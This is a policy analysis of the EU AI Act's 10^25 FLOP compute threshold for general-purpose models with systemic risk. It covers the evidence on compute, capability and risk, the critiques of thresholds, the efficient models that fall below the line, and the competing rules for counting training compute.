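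The differences between models from the same company are the result hardest to reconcile with a fixed threshold. After allowing for compute and release date, Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency needed 1/41 of the compute to reach the same test performance as one at the 10th percentile. An efficient model trained with 10^24 FLOP could thus match an inefficient one from the same developer trained with 4 × 10^25. If the spread is roughly symmetrical, the advantage over a typical model is about sixfold, so the efficient model would match a typical one trained with about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles was 186-fold, possibly because some developers had aimed for mathematical skill.

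The result is very different at the top of the field, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute and find that growth in compute can account for the whole rise in the top score. The training compute of the best models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, which far outweighed other factors. This estimate comes from applying the regression to the best model at the start, Llama 2 70B, and the best at the end, GPT-4.5. It is good evidence about what raised the top score, but it doesn't mean that ranking a dozen leading models by compute would be right 80% to 90% of the time.

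Other studies broadly agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many benchmarks into one capability scale, an approach Epoch AI also uses for its Capabilities Index. The paper cites a 2024 study that found benchmark performance "moderately predictable" from compute, and other work in which general capabilities rose in line with the logarithm of compute within certain model families. Models in one family usually share their methods and much of their data, so compute is the main difference between them. A legal threshold has to compare models from different families and companies, whose methods and data also differ.

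Combining tests into one scale also smooths out their individual quirks, which makes compute look like a better predictor. Erben and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and performance averaged over many tasks as weak but usable for forecasting, and say that compute does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Predicting whether a model can do a particular dangerous thing means predicting its performance on one task or a few.

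For a threshold, the average model at each level of compute may matter less than the best ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates this upper edge by fitting a curve through a high percentile of scores at each level of compute. It ignores the single best model because the best score in a group tends to rise simply because more developers have tried, and because some exceptional scores come from contamination, when test questions have leaked into the training data. This is the right choice for a developer who wants to know what a given amount of compute will probably achieve. A regulator can also ignore a model that has memorised the test, but has more reason to worry about one that is exceptionally good for its compute, because a compute threshold would miss it.

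### From general capability to danger

There is much less evidence for the last link, between capabilities and systemic risk. It consists mostly of arguments and single cases, and Erben and colleagues say the relationship "remains poorly understood".

The basic argument for linking capability to risk is that many abilities have both good and bad uses. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more, so a failure does more harm. But they also consider the link loose, because the harm a capability does depends on whether it helps attackers more than defenders, how many people want to misuse it, how well equipped they are, and how well society can withstand an attack or an accident. Capable models may even be safer in some ways, because they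 make fewer mistakes and can be harder to trick into ignoring their safeguards. Heim and Koessler think it is currently impossible to say which effect is stronger.

Some dangerous abilities need hardly any general capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers had it look for the most toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. The article also mentions AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins and took very little compute to train compared with the leading language models. The article concludes that a compute threshold may not restrict capabilities in such fields in practice.

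These cases are stronger evidence against compute as a general measure of danger than against the Act's use of it. Chapter V covers only general-purpose models, so it would not cover MegaSyn or AlphaFold, which each do one kind of job, however much compute they took. The harder question for the Act is whether the most capable general-purpose models are also the most dangerous. The Act largely defines them as such, so a provider whose model trails the leaders on general tests can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, even if it is unusually good at, say, chemistry.

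### Why a crude measure can still be a useful filter

Heim and Koessler's case for compute as a first filter rests on practical advantages that have little to do with how closely compute correlates with capability. Better measures come too late or cost too much to apply to every model. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it can have security measures in place during training. Outsiders can check the figure. A cloud provider, for example, knows roughly how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the training data or the model's design. Compute is also harder to game than a test. A developer can tune a model to do badly on one particular test without making it much less capable, but if it cuts compute and changes nothing else, it gets a weaker model.

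Training compute also indicates how much a model cost to train. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, assuming that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. These estimates cover only the final large training run, not staff or earlier experiments. Such costs help keep small developers below a compute threshold, but this protection weakens over time because the computation a dollar buys has been doubling roughly every two years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost less than $2 million after four years.

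This does not make compute a good basis for deciding what a provider must do about a model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of threshold for that decision.

| Threshold | What it measures | Main weakness | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Very imperfect proxy for risk | Select models for closer examination |
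| Capability | What the model can do in evaluations | Still only a proxy for risk | Trigger additional safety measures |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Estimates are highly unreliable | Help to decide where capability thresholds should be |

Risk thresholds are normal in other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year. An AI risk threshold might limit how much a model raises the chance that a criminal group succeeds in a serious cyberattack. In principle this is what society cares about, but nobody can yet estimate such a probability with any confidence. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies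 first decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without extra protection, and then rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

The AI Act only partly fits this scheme. It defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to other models, so they are not a capability threshold in this sense. Crossing the compute threshold also brings duties on security and risk reduction, in addition to closer examination.

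### Hooker's critique and the replies

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the best-known criticism of compute thresholds, calls them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker then headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the language model company Cohere, which based its own policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, on her essay.

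Her main evidence is that small models have repeatedly outperformed larger ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Llama-3 8B, Gemma 27B and Cohere's own Command R 35B. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes this to better data and training methods, and to techniques such as distillation and the use of more inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) also treats the growing use of inference compute as a threat to training-compute thresholds.

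The examples are slightly weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they look, because they compare models by parameters, while the law counts operations. Small models often train on much more text, as Qwen3-8B did, and this probably closed part of the compute gap for some of the small models that outperformed larger ones. Still, the later study by Mertens and colleagues did use compute, and the 41-fold spread it found shows that Hooker was right about the basic pattern.

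She also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which level of compute. Scaling laws, she says, have held reliably only for loss, and they are often based on fewer than 100 models. Results for actual tasks are inconsistent, though she allows for exceptions such as code generation, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Most of this agrees with the evidence above. Her argument is a strong objection to the claim that danger begins at 10^25, but a weaker objection to using compute only to decide which models to examine first.

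She also points out that compute needs vary by type of model. Code and biology models typically need less, while multilingual models need more for each language they cover. At the same level of compute, a model that serves many languages may therefore be less capable in each of them than a model that concentrates on one. This is awkward for an EU rule, since covering all 24 of the EU's official languages could put a European developer over the threshold.

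Hooker also discusses xTrimoPGLM, a biological model that exceeded the American order's separate 10^23 threshold for such models by a factor of six. She sees no clear sign that models of this size were more dangerous than their predecessors. A developer could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data under half of the total, so the rule depended as much on the mix of data as on what the model could do.

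One of her objections is weaker against the Act. She points out that two models with the same compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. The Commission deliberately leaves safeguards out of the classification, with good reason, because others can sometimes remove or bypass safety training while the underlying ability remains.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds are for. They agree, citing her, that compute is a very crude proxy, but say that the regulations she criticises mostly use it as a first filter.

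*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, defends thresholds more bluntly, against both Hooker and California's governor, who had questioned them the month before. It argues that if regulators dropped the threshold and tested for dangerous capabilities directly, they would have to require expensive evaluations of every new model. That could include thousands of models that almost certainly pose no such danger, and many start-ups could not afford the evaluations. The article concedes that small models sometimes outperform larger ones, but notes that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in such models first.

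This is a good way to decide where to look for abilities that no model has had before. It doesn't help much with finding models that acquire the same abilities a year or two later with less compute, a question Transformer explicitly leaves aside. Hooker's preferred solution, a threshold that is updated as the field changes and uses several measures, is partly meant to catch those later models.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which models the rule is meant to identify. Compute predicts fairly well which models will set new records, but it is a poor guide to how less advanced models compare. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of capability over time. In 2023 the 10^25 threshold roughly did what they recommend. They judged that by 2025 it would also capture models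 of an earlier generation that probably posed no systemic risk. Unless the threshold is raised, it will increasingly be used to distinguish between models well behind the most advanced ones, where a developer's methods and data can easily outweigh a tenfold difference in compute.

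## Why can a model below the line be as capable as one above it?

The 10^25 threshold misses some models that are as capable as the leading ones (false negatives) and includes some that are well behind them (false positives). False negatives have several causes, which often occur together in one model, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

### Algorithmic progress

The broadest cause is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. Mixture-of-experts designs are one example. Cleaner data also reduces compute, because less of it goes on text from which the model learns little. A better optimiser, the procedure that turns each error into a change in the parameters, can reach the same loss in fewer steps. Most such improvements are modest, but their effects multiply. Three improvements that each cut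 compute by 30% reduce the requirement to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third of the original.

Researchers express the pace as the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year. A common estimate is about 3. Another is about 6, with wide uncertainty. The difference between them grows quickly. Take a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Three years later it would need:

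at 3x a year: 10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

at 6x a year: 10^25 / 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

The first figure is less than a twentieth of the Act's threshold. The second is below 10^23, the Commission's indicative minimum for classifying a model as general-purpose.

The same arithmetic gives the time until a new capability becomes available below the threshold. If the first model with some ability was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer could reproduce that ability with 10^25 FLOP after about three and a half years at the slower rate, or a little over two years at the faster one.

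The estimates differ because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. To measure it cleanly, researchers would have to train the same large model with and without each new technique. Erben and colleagues call such experiments prohibitively expensive and suggest that regulators might fund some. Researchers therefore mostly compare models from different years and attribute to algorithmic progress any improvement that compute does not explain. Their estimates then depend on which tests they use, which models they include, and whether they count gains from sources such as copying a stronger model as progress.

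Estimates are higher still for catch-up, the speed at which later developers reproduce a leader's results with less compute. The leader was trying to get there first and probably used more compute than it needed. Its followers know that the goal is reachable, can read about some of the methods, and can train on the leader's outputs. Catch-up is arguably the rate that matters for a threshold, since a single low-compute model with a dangerous ability is enough to cause a false negative. It is also the easiest rate to exaggerate, because the model that reaches a given score with the least compute tends to be better at the test than at anything else.

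When a company doesn't publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these figures, may infer it from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, but the estimate based on its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-V2 was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the estimate was 4.6 times as high.

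### Learning from a larger model

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Ordinary training shows a model only which word came next in a text. Suppose the text is "the doctor prescribed" and the next word is "aspirin". The teacher can also supply probabilities for the next word, such as 50% for aspirin, 30% for ibuprofen and 10% for rest. The student learns from one example that all three are reasonable and roughly how reasonable each one is, which it would otherwise have to learn from many separate texts. In a simpler version, the teacher writes worked answers and the student trains on them as ordinary text. This needs no access to the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can do it with a competitor's model.

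The student's own training can be a small part of the computation behind its abilities. Suppose a teacher the size of Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens for a student with eight billion parameters. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training the student takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total, and training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The counting rules determine how much of the computation for writing the text and training the teacher belongs in the student's total.

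Erben and colleagues give an example with synthetic data, which is text that a model has written for use in training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model used to need about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Fine-tuning a model with 1.3 billion parameters on good synthetic data raised its score from 45% to 68% and used roughly 2% as much compute as its original training. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%.

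These small models were good at one kind of problem, though, and seem to lack the larger models' flexibility across subjects. A distilled model learns what its teacher model demonstrates, so a developer who wants general ability has to pay for demonstrations of almost everything. Distillation therefore explains a small model that excels at mathematics or programming much better than it explains one that rivals the leading models across subjects. Not every efficient model is distilled, either. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that the company did not use a larger or more expensive model in any way to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

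### Training after pre-training

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict a huge amount of text, which has traditionally taken nearly all the compute. They then post-train the model to make it useful. Erben and colleagues estimate that one common form of post-training, fine-tuning on example conversations, took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, or 1% of the pre-training compute.

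Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model learns from its own attempts. The model tries a task many times, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing code, and a program checks which attempts succeeded. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. With enough repetition, a model can learn to break a problem into steps, notice a mistake and start again, even if few texts in its training data show this.

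The Chinese company DeepSeek put about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 into post-training. According to Erben and colleagues, that 20% improved the model disproportionately compared with the other 80%, though they caution that R1 is a single example. They admit that they would not have predicted the shift a year earlier.

Operations used for reinforcement learning count toward a model's training total, so a long enough run could take the model over the threshold. But each of these operations can improve certain abilities much more than an operation used for pre-training. Two models with the same total may differ greatly in mathematics or programming because their developers divided it differently between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The effect is probably strongest where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that the model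 already produces occasionally, and a weak pre-trained model may never produce one.

### More computation per answer

More inference compute, the operations used to run a model, can also raise its performance after training. For example, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts and keep the best.

The benefit of repeated attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent and someone can recognise a correct solution. With a probability p of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

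1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The real chance is lower because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and more attempts do not help if the model has no chance of solving the problem. Extra inference compute helps a model make better use of what it has learned, but does not supply a fact it never learned unless the model uses the extra steps to look it up.

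None of this changes the training compute, which is the figure the Act uses. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs roughly 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so a short answer of 500 tokens takes about 3.7 × 10^13 operations and a long one, with 50,000 tokens of reasoning, takes about 3.7 × 10^15. The long answer may be far better, but it adds nothing to the training compute. If training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, the model would have to write nearly 900 million of the long answers to use as much compute as its training did.

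A model's training compute is a single amount, but its capabilities depend on how much its user spends on running it. For this reason, Epoch AI declines to estimate the training compute of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 from their test scores. The timing is awkward for the Act because a provider estimates training compute before the main training run, while other people may find better ways of running the model long after its release.

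### DeepSeek-V3 and a successor from 2026

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the standard example of a capable model below the threshold. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed other open models and came close to the leading closed ones. A company's tests of its own product deserve some suspicion, but R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, similarly impressed outsiders. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) cites R1 as an example of Chinese open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) that were closing the gap with American frontier models released only months before.

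R1 is also below the threshold. If V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations were 80% of R1's total, that total was about 4.1 × 10^24. OpenAI's o1, the obvious comparison, is probably above the threshold, although Epoch AI bases that judgement on o1's presumed base model and OpenAI's resources. R1 combines a sparse architecture, a lot of reinforcement learning and long reasoning at inference, so it isn't possible to tell from R1 which of them matters most.

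A more recent case is GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026. It has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or two-thirds of the threshold. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Epoch AI scores that model at 152.7 on its Capabilities Index, with a margin of error from 149 to 160, but lists no training compute for it. If Z.ai built GLM-5.2 on GLM-5, as the name suggests, it would exceed the threshold only if the later training added almost half as much compute as GLM-5 had used.

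Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 on the same index, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25. GLM-5.2, which may well be below the threshold, is thus far ahead of a model that is very probably above it. Part of that lead may come from inference compute, because the GLM-5.2 entry is for a setting called "max", but this weakness in the comparison hardly matters to someone who wants to know what the model can do.

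DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 also suggest that some false negatives will disappear without any change to the rule, because efficient developers are scaling up too. GLM-5 used about twice as much compute as V3, and another doubling would put GLM-5's successor in the upper tier.

### Narrow models

A protein model can become very good at its one subject with little compute. It learns from sequences of amino acids, which use an alphabet of about twenty letters, and does not have to learn law, French or programming. Whether a model like this is dangerous depends mainly on what its data covers and what a specialist could do with its output, rather than on its general capability.

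Epoch AI found no publicly disclosed biological models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. xTrimoPGLM, the large biological model in Hooker's essay, used about 6% of that amount.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. Chapter V would still leave out single-purpose models, while a threshold of 10^23 would bring in many harmless chatbots. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism of leading companies' safety frameworks, arguing that they concentrate on misuse of the most advanced capabilities and so neglect the risks of current models, especially in combination with smaller, specialised tools. The paper does not work through a case, but the combination is plausible because a general model could help someone without specialist training use a specialised one.

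Image generators show a milder version of the same mismatch. The developer of Stable Diffusion 3 reported using less than 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards in mid-2025, although its developer probably lacked the resources for a 10^25 FLOP training run, and Epoch AI lists no image model above the threshold. Video takes much more computation. OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 are probably above the threshold, and Meta's Movie Gen was just under it. A threshold chosen with chatbots in mind includes some of the best video generators and, as far as anyone can tell, none of the best image generators, for reasons that have little to do with how much harm fake images can cause.

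### Models above the line that have fallen behind

A model's training compute does not fall, so a model above the threshold at release stays above it, even though it remains among the most advanced models for a much shorter time. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for longer than any model since, and the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted just over three months.

The compute figures for the first three models below are from Epoch AI, and the last two follow from the calculations above.

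| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 160% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 68% |

The Act presumes that the first three models have high-impact capabilities and makes no such presumption about the other two, which is nearly the opposite of how their capabilities compare. The provider of an old model should have a fairly good case for rebutting the presumption, but the Commission has to review that case when it could be spending the time on a newer model.

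New models can also be false positives, because an inefficient developer may use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a mediocre model. Epoch AI's list of models above the threshold includes Metabrain AI, from the oil company Aramco, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, alongside better-known models.

**How many models are above the threshold?** Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models trained with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more, and could not rule out that another 22 also reach that level. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the number is certainly higher now. The list also omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere estimates took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, the most of any known training run.

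Even the figure of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI rates only nine of the estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. In its wider database, it expects a "speculative" estimate to be right only to within a factor of 30 in either direction. The list also covers models worldwide, whether or not they are offered in the Union, and includes one, Llama 4 Behemoth, that was still in training. Epoch AI leaves out variants built on a model it has already counted, but a regulator might count some of them separately.

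The number of models above the threshold will grow fast if it stays at 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These projections leave out variants and many lesser-known models.

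The same work projects much slower growth in the number of models near the frontier, defined as those trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. In its median scenario there are only 11 such models in 2030. Most models that cross a fixed threshold in the coming years will therefore be some way behind the leaders when they do.

### Progress also lifts the largest models

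Defenders of compute thresholds can answer much of this by pointing out that a better method usually works for large models as well as small ones, so the companies with the most compute benefit too. According to Erben and colleagues, the industry has tended to use efficiency gains to build larger models rather than to spend less.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If training methods also become three times as efficient each year, the best-funded developers' effective compute, meaning the compute the old methods would have needed for the same result, grows 15-fold a year. The effective compute of a developer that stays at 10^25 FLOP grows only threefold. Its models would keep improving but fall further behind the leaders every year.

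This reply is strong because the Act defines high-impact capabilities in relative terms. DeepSeek-V3 may match the best models of 2023 without being among the best of 2026. Current scores fit the argument. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Capabilities Index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, well ahead of GLM-5.2.

The reply assumes, though, that the leaders keep turning extra compute into extra capability, and Grok 4 doesn't fit that assumption well. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' better methods. Other companies had been spending heavily on experiments to find which training recipes work before committing to a long run. This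 case shows that the company with the largest run doesn't always have the best model, but not that a 10^24 model can lead the field, since Claude Opus 4 was itself probably well above 10^25.

The more serious limit is that a dangerous ability can stay dangerous after a better model appears. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, scored as high as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. A regulator watching only the largest training runs might see a new ability appear little more than half a year before anyone could download a model that has it.

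## What counts towards a model's training compute?

A developer has to know how much of the computation used in distillation and reinforcement learning counts before it can tell whether a model is above 10^25 FLOP. Article 51 specifies only that the total is "cumulative". Recital 111 adds that it covers activities meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

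The details of what counts are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission's website lists no revision after the July 2025 text. In a study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues propose their own counting rules. These have no legal force, but the study explains the reasons for them at more length than the annex does.

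The European Commission starts from a broad rule that providers should account for all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues take a narrower approach, although they call it "inclusionary by default". They count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They exclude computation that improves the model less directly, such as producing a data set that any developer could use.

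The Commission's broad rule applies only to the 10^25 threshold. For the lower 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so the same model can have two different totals.

### Two ways to estimate the total

A provider can work out its training compute from the chips it used:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

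Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. For language models it is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a company uses 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, for 70 days at 40% utilisation:

5,000 × (70 × 86,400) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

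The other method works from the model's architecture and, for a dense transformer, uses the 6 × parameters × tokens rule. If the company in the example trained a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, this method gives:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (14 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

The estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 and are on opposite sides of the threshold. This gap is realistic, since Erben and colleagues found an average difference of the same size when they compared the two methods on 23 models. The methods differ partly because the hardware method counts small operations that the formula ignores. The formula also leaves out some of the work of relating each token to the others in the text, which grows with the text's length. For Llama 3.1 405B, a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 instead of the formula's 3.8 × 10^25.

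The Commission lets providers use either method, or another one, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. In the example, a true total of either 9.5 × 10^24 or 1.05 × 10^25 would be within 30% of both estimates. Erben and colleagues would instead require both estimates and take their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is 1.004 × 10^25, just above the threshold. But the annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean, which is 9.9 × 10^24, just below it. This inconsistency would rarely matter, since the two averages are less than 2% apart here.

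Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. Its main drawback is that it can't separate computation that counts from computation that doesn't if both ran on the same chips. Their proposal would let a provider leave minor techniques out of its detailed records if together these make up less than 20% of total compute. The Commission has no such exemption. For a model at the threshold, 20% is 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-V2.

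Both documents count every operation equally, whether the chip stores its numbers in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed, so the hardware method has to use the peak speed for the format used in training. Erben and colleagues argue that, for a given number of operations, precision makes little difference to capability. They also suggest that the factor of 6 in the formula could fall to 0.16 for an experimental design with one-bit parameters. This is inconsistent with counting every operation equally, because they derive the figure from the energy the design saves rather than from the number of operations it performs.

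### What goes into the total

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts, though the annex does not name it | Counts, including the model's own attempts |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts unless the data is public | Does not count if the data is reusable |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
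| Merging trained models | Training of all of them counts | Same, with a shared base counted once |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | Training of all of them counts | Only the largest total counts |
| Training auxiliary models | Does not count | Does not count, unless the models train each other |
| Failed experiments | Does not count | Does not count |
| Inference after release | Does not count | Does not count |

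Pre-training and fine-tuning clearly count, since both change the model's parameters directly. Developers sometimes freeze some parameters while they fine-tune the rest. A frozen parameter still takes part in the calculation, but it requires about four operations per token instead of six because the software doesn't calculate how to change it.

The compute used in reinforcement learning is harder to count because the model first has to produce the attempts from which it learns. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on that move took only 10^11, so counting only the parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues count both the search and the training, because the moves reflected the program's own level of play at the time and would have been much less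 useful for training another model.

The imbalance is smaller for language models. If a model generates eight answers of equal length and is trained only on the best one, generation takes 16 operations per parameter for every six used in training. The Commission's general rule appears to count generation too, since all eight answers clearly contribute to the model's capabilities.

For mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch, only the active parameters count towards training compute. The Commission's formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens, uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission restricts it to dense models.

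### Synthetic data and distillation

The guidelines and the study differ most clearly on synthetic data. The Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer later discards. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find those ten. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may not be able to distinguish it from other public text.

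Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. Such data keeps its value after the training run and can help to train quite different models, much like a data set written by people. It is also hard to audit. UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers used to train models on people's preferences, drew on 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed training compute. But recital 111 names synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge, so the Commission's rule is closer to the law on this point.

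The compute used to produce a text counts towards the total if the text is private but not if it is public, even though the text has the same effect on the model. A company that buys private data from another may not know how much compute was used to produce it. Erben and colleagues warn against treating data from inside and outside a company differently, since someone has used the compute either way.

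In distillation, Erben and colleagues and the Commission both exclude the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total. They seem to agree that the compute used to run the teacher can count. Erben and colleagues include it when the teacher supplies probabilities during the student's training, and the Commission's rule on private synthetic data covers text generated by the teacher.

A model's training compute total depends heavily on these choices. In the earlier example, a teacher model the size of Llama 3.1 405B writes a trillion tokens for a student with eight billion parameters. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, writing the text takes 8.1 × 10^23, and training the teacher took 3.8 × 10^25.

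| How the student's compute is counted | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, with the text as reusable data | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Commission, if the text is public | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Commission, if the text is private and the developer uses all of it | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Commission, if the text is private and the developer keeps a tenth of what the teacher writes | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| Neither document: teacher's training included | 3.9 × 10^25 |

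In the fourth row, the teacher generates ten trillion tokens, from which the developer selects one trillion. If it generated a little over twelve trillion, the student would cross the 10^25 threshold, almost entirely because of compute spent on text it was never trained on. But for the 10^23 threshold, the Commission counts only compute used for parameter updates, so the student's total would still be 4.8 × 10^22. On compute alone, the student would exceed the threshold for systemic risk but fall short of the one for being a general-purpose model. It is hard to believe that anyone intended this result, though the Commission could avoid it by finding that the student is, exceptionally, general enough to qualify.

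Leaving out the teacher's training is harder to reconcile with the Commission's general rule, because that training clearly contributes to what the student can do. There is a practical reason to exclude it, though. One teacher can train hundreds of students, and counting all of its 3.8 × 10^25 operations towards each student would put every one in the upper tier, including very weak ones. A fairer share would depend on how much of the teacher's ability each student had picked up, and Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to convert that into operations. But with the teacher's training excluded, a student's total is a poor indicator of how capable its teacher was.

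### Merged models and helper models

Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one set, for example by averaging them. The Commission adds up the compute used to train the parameters that go into the merged model. Erben and colleagues do the same but specify that a shared starting point counts only once. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three specialised versions with another 10^24 FLOP each and merges them, the total is 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding up all the compute behind each version would count the base model three times and give 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

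If a developer trains text and image components separately and then fuses them into one model, their training compute also counts together under the study's rules. Erben and colleagues point out that adding the compute tends to overstate the capability gained by merging, because two merged models are not twice as capable as one.

For a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, the study makes an exception to adding up training compute and recommends using only the largest single total, because the assembled model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 rather than 10^26. The Commission's guidelines include the training of pre-existing parameters whenever a new model incorporates them. Five models trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each would therefore count as 1.5 × 10^25 under the guidelines and only 3 × 10^24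 under the study's recommendation.

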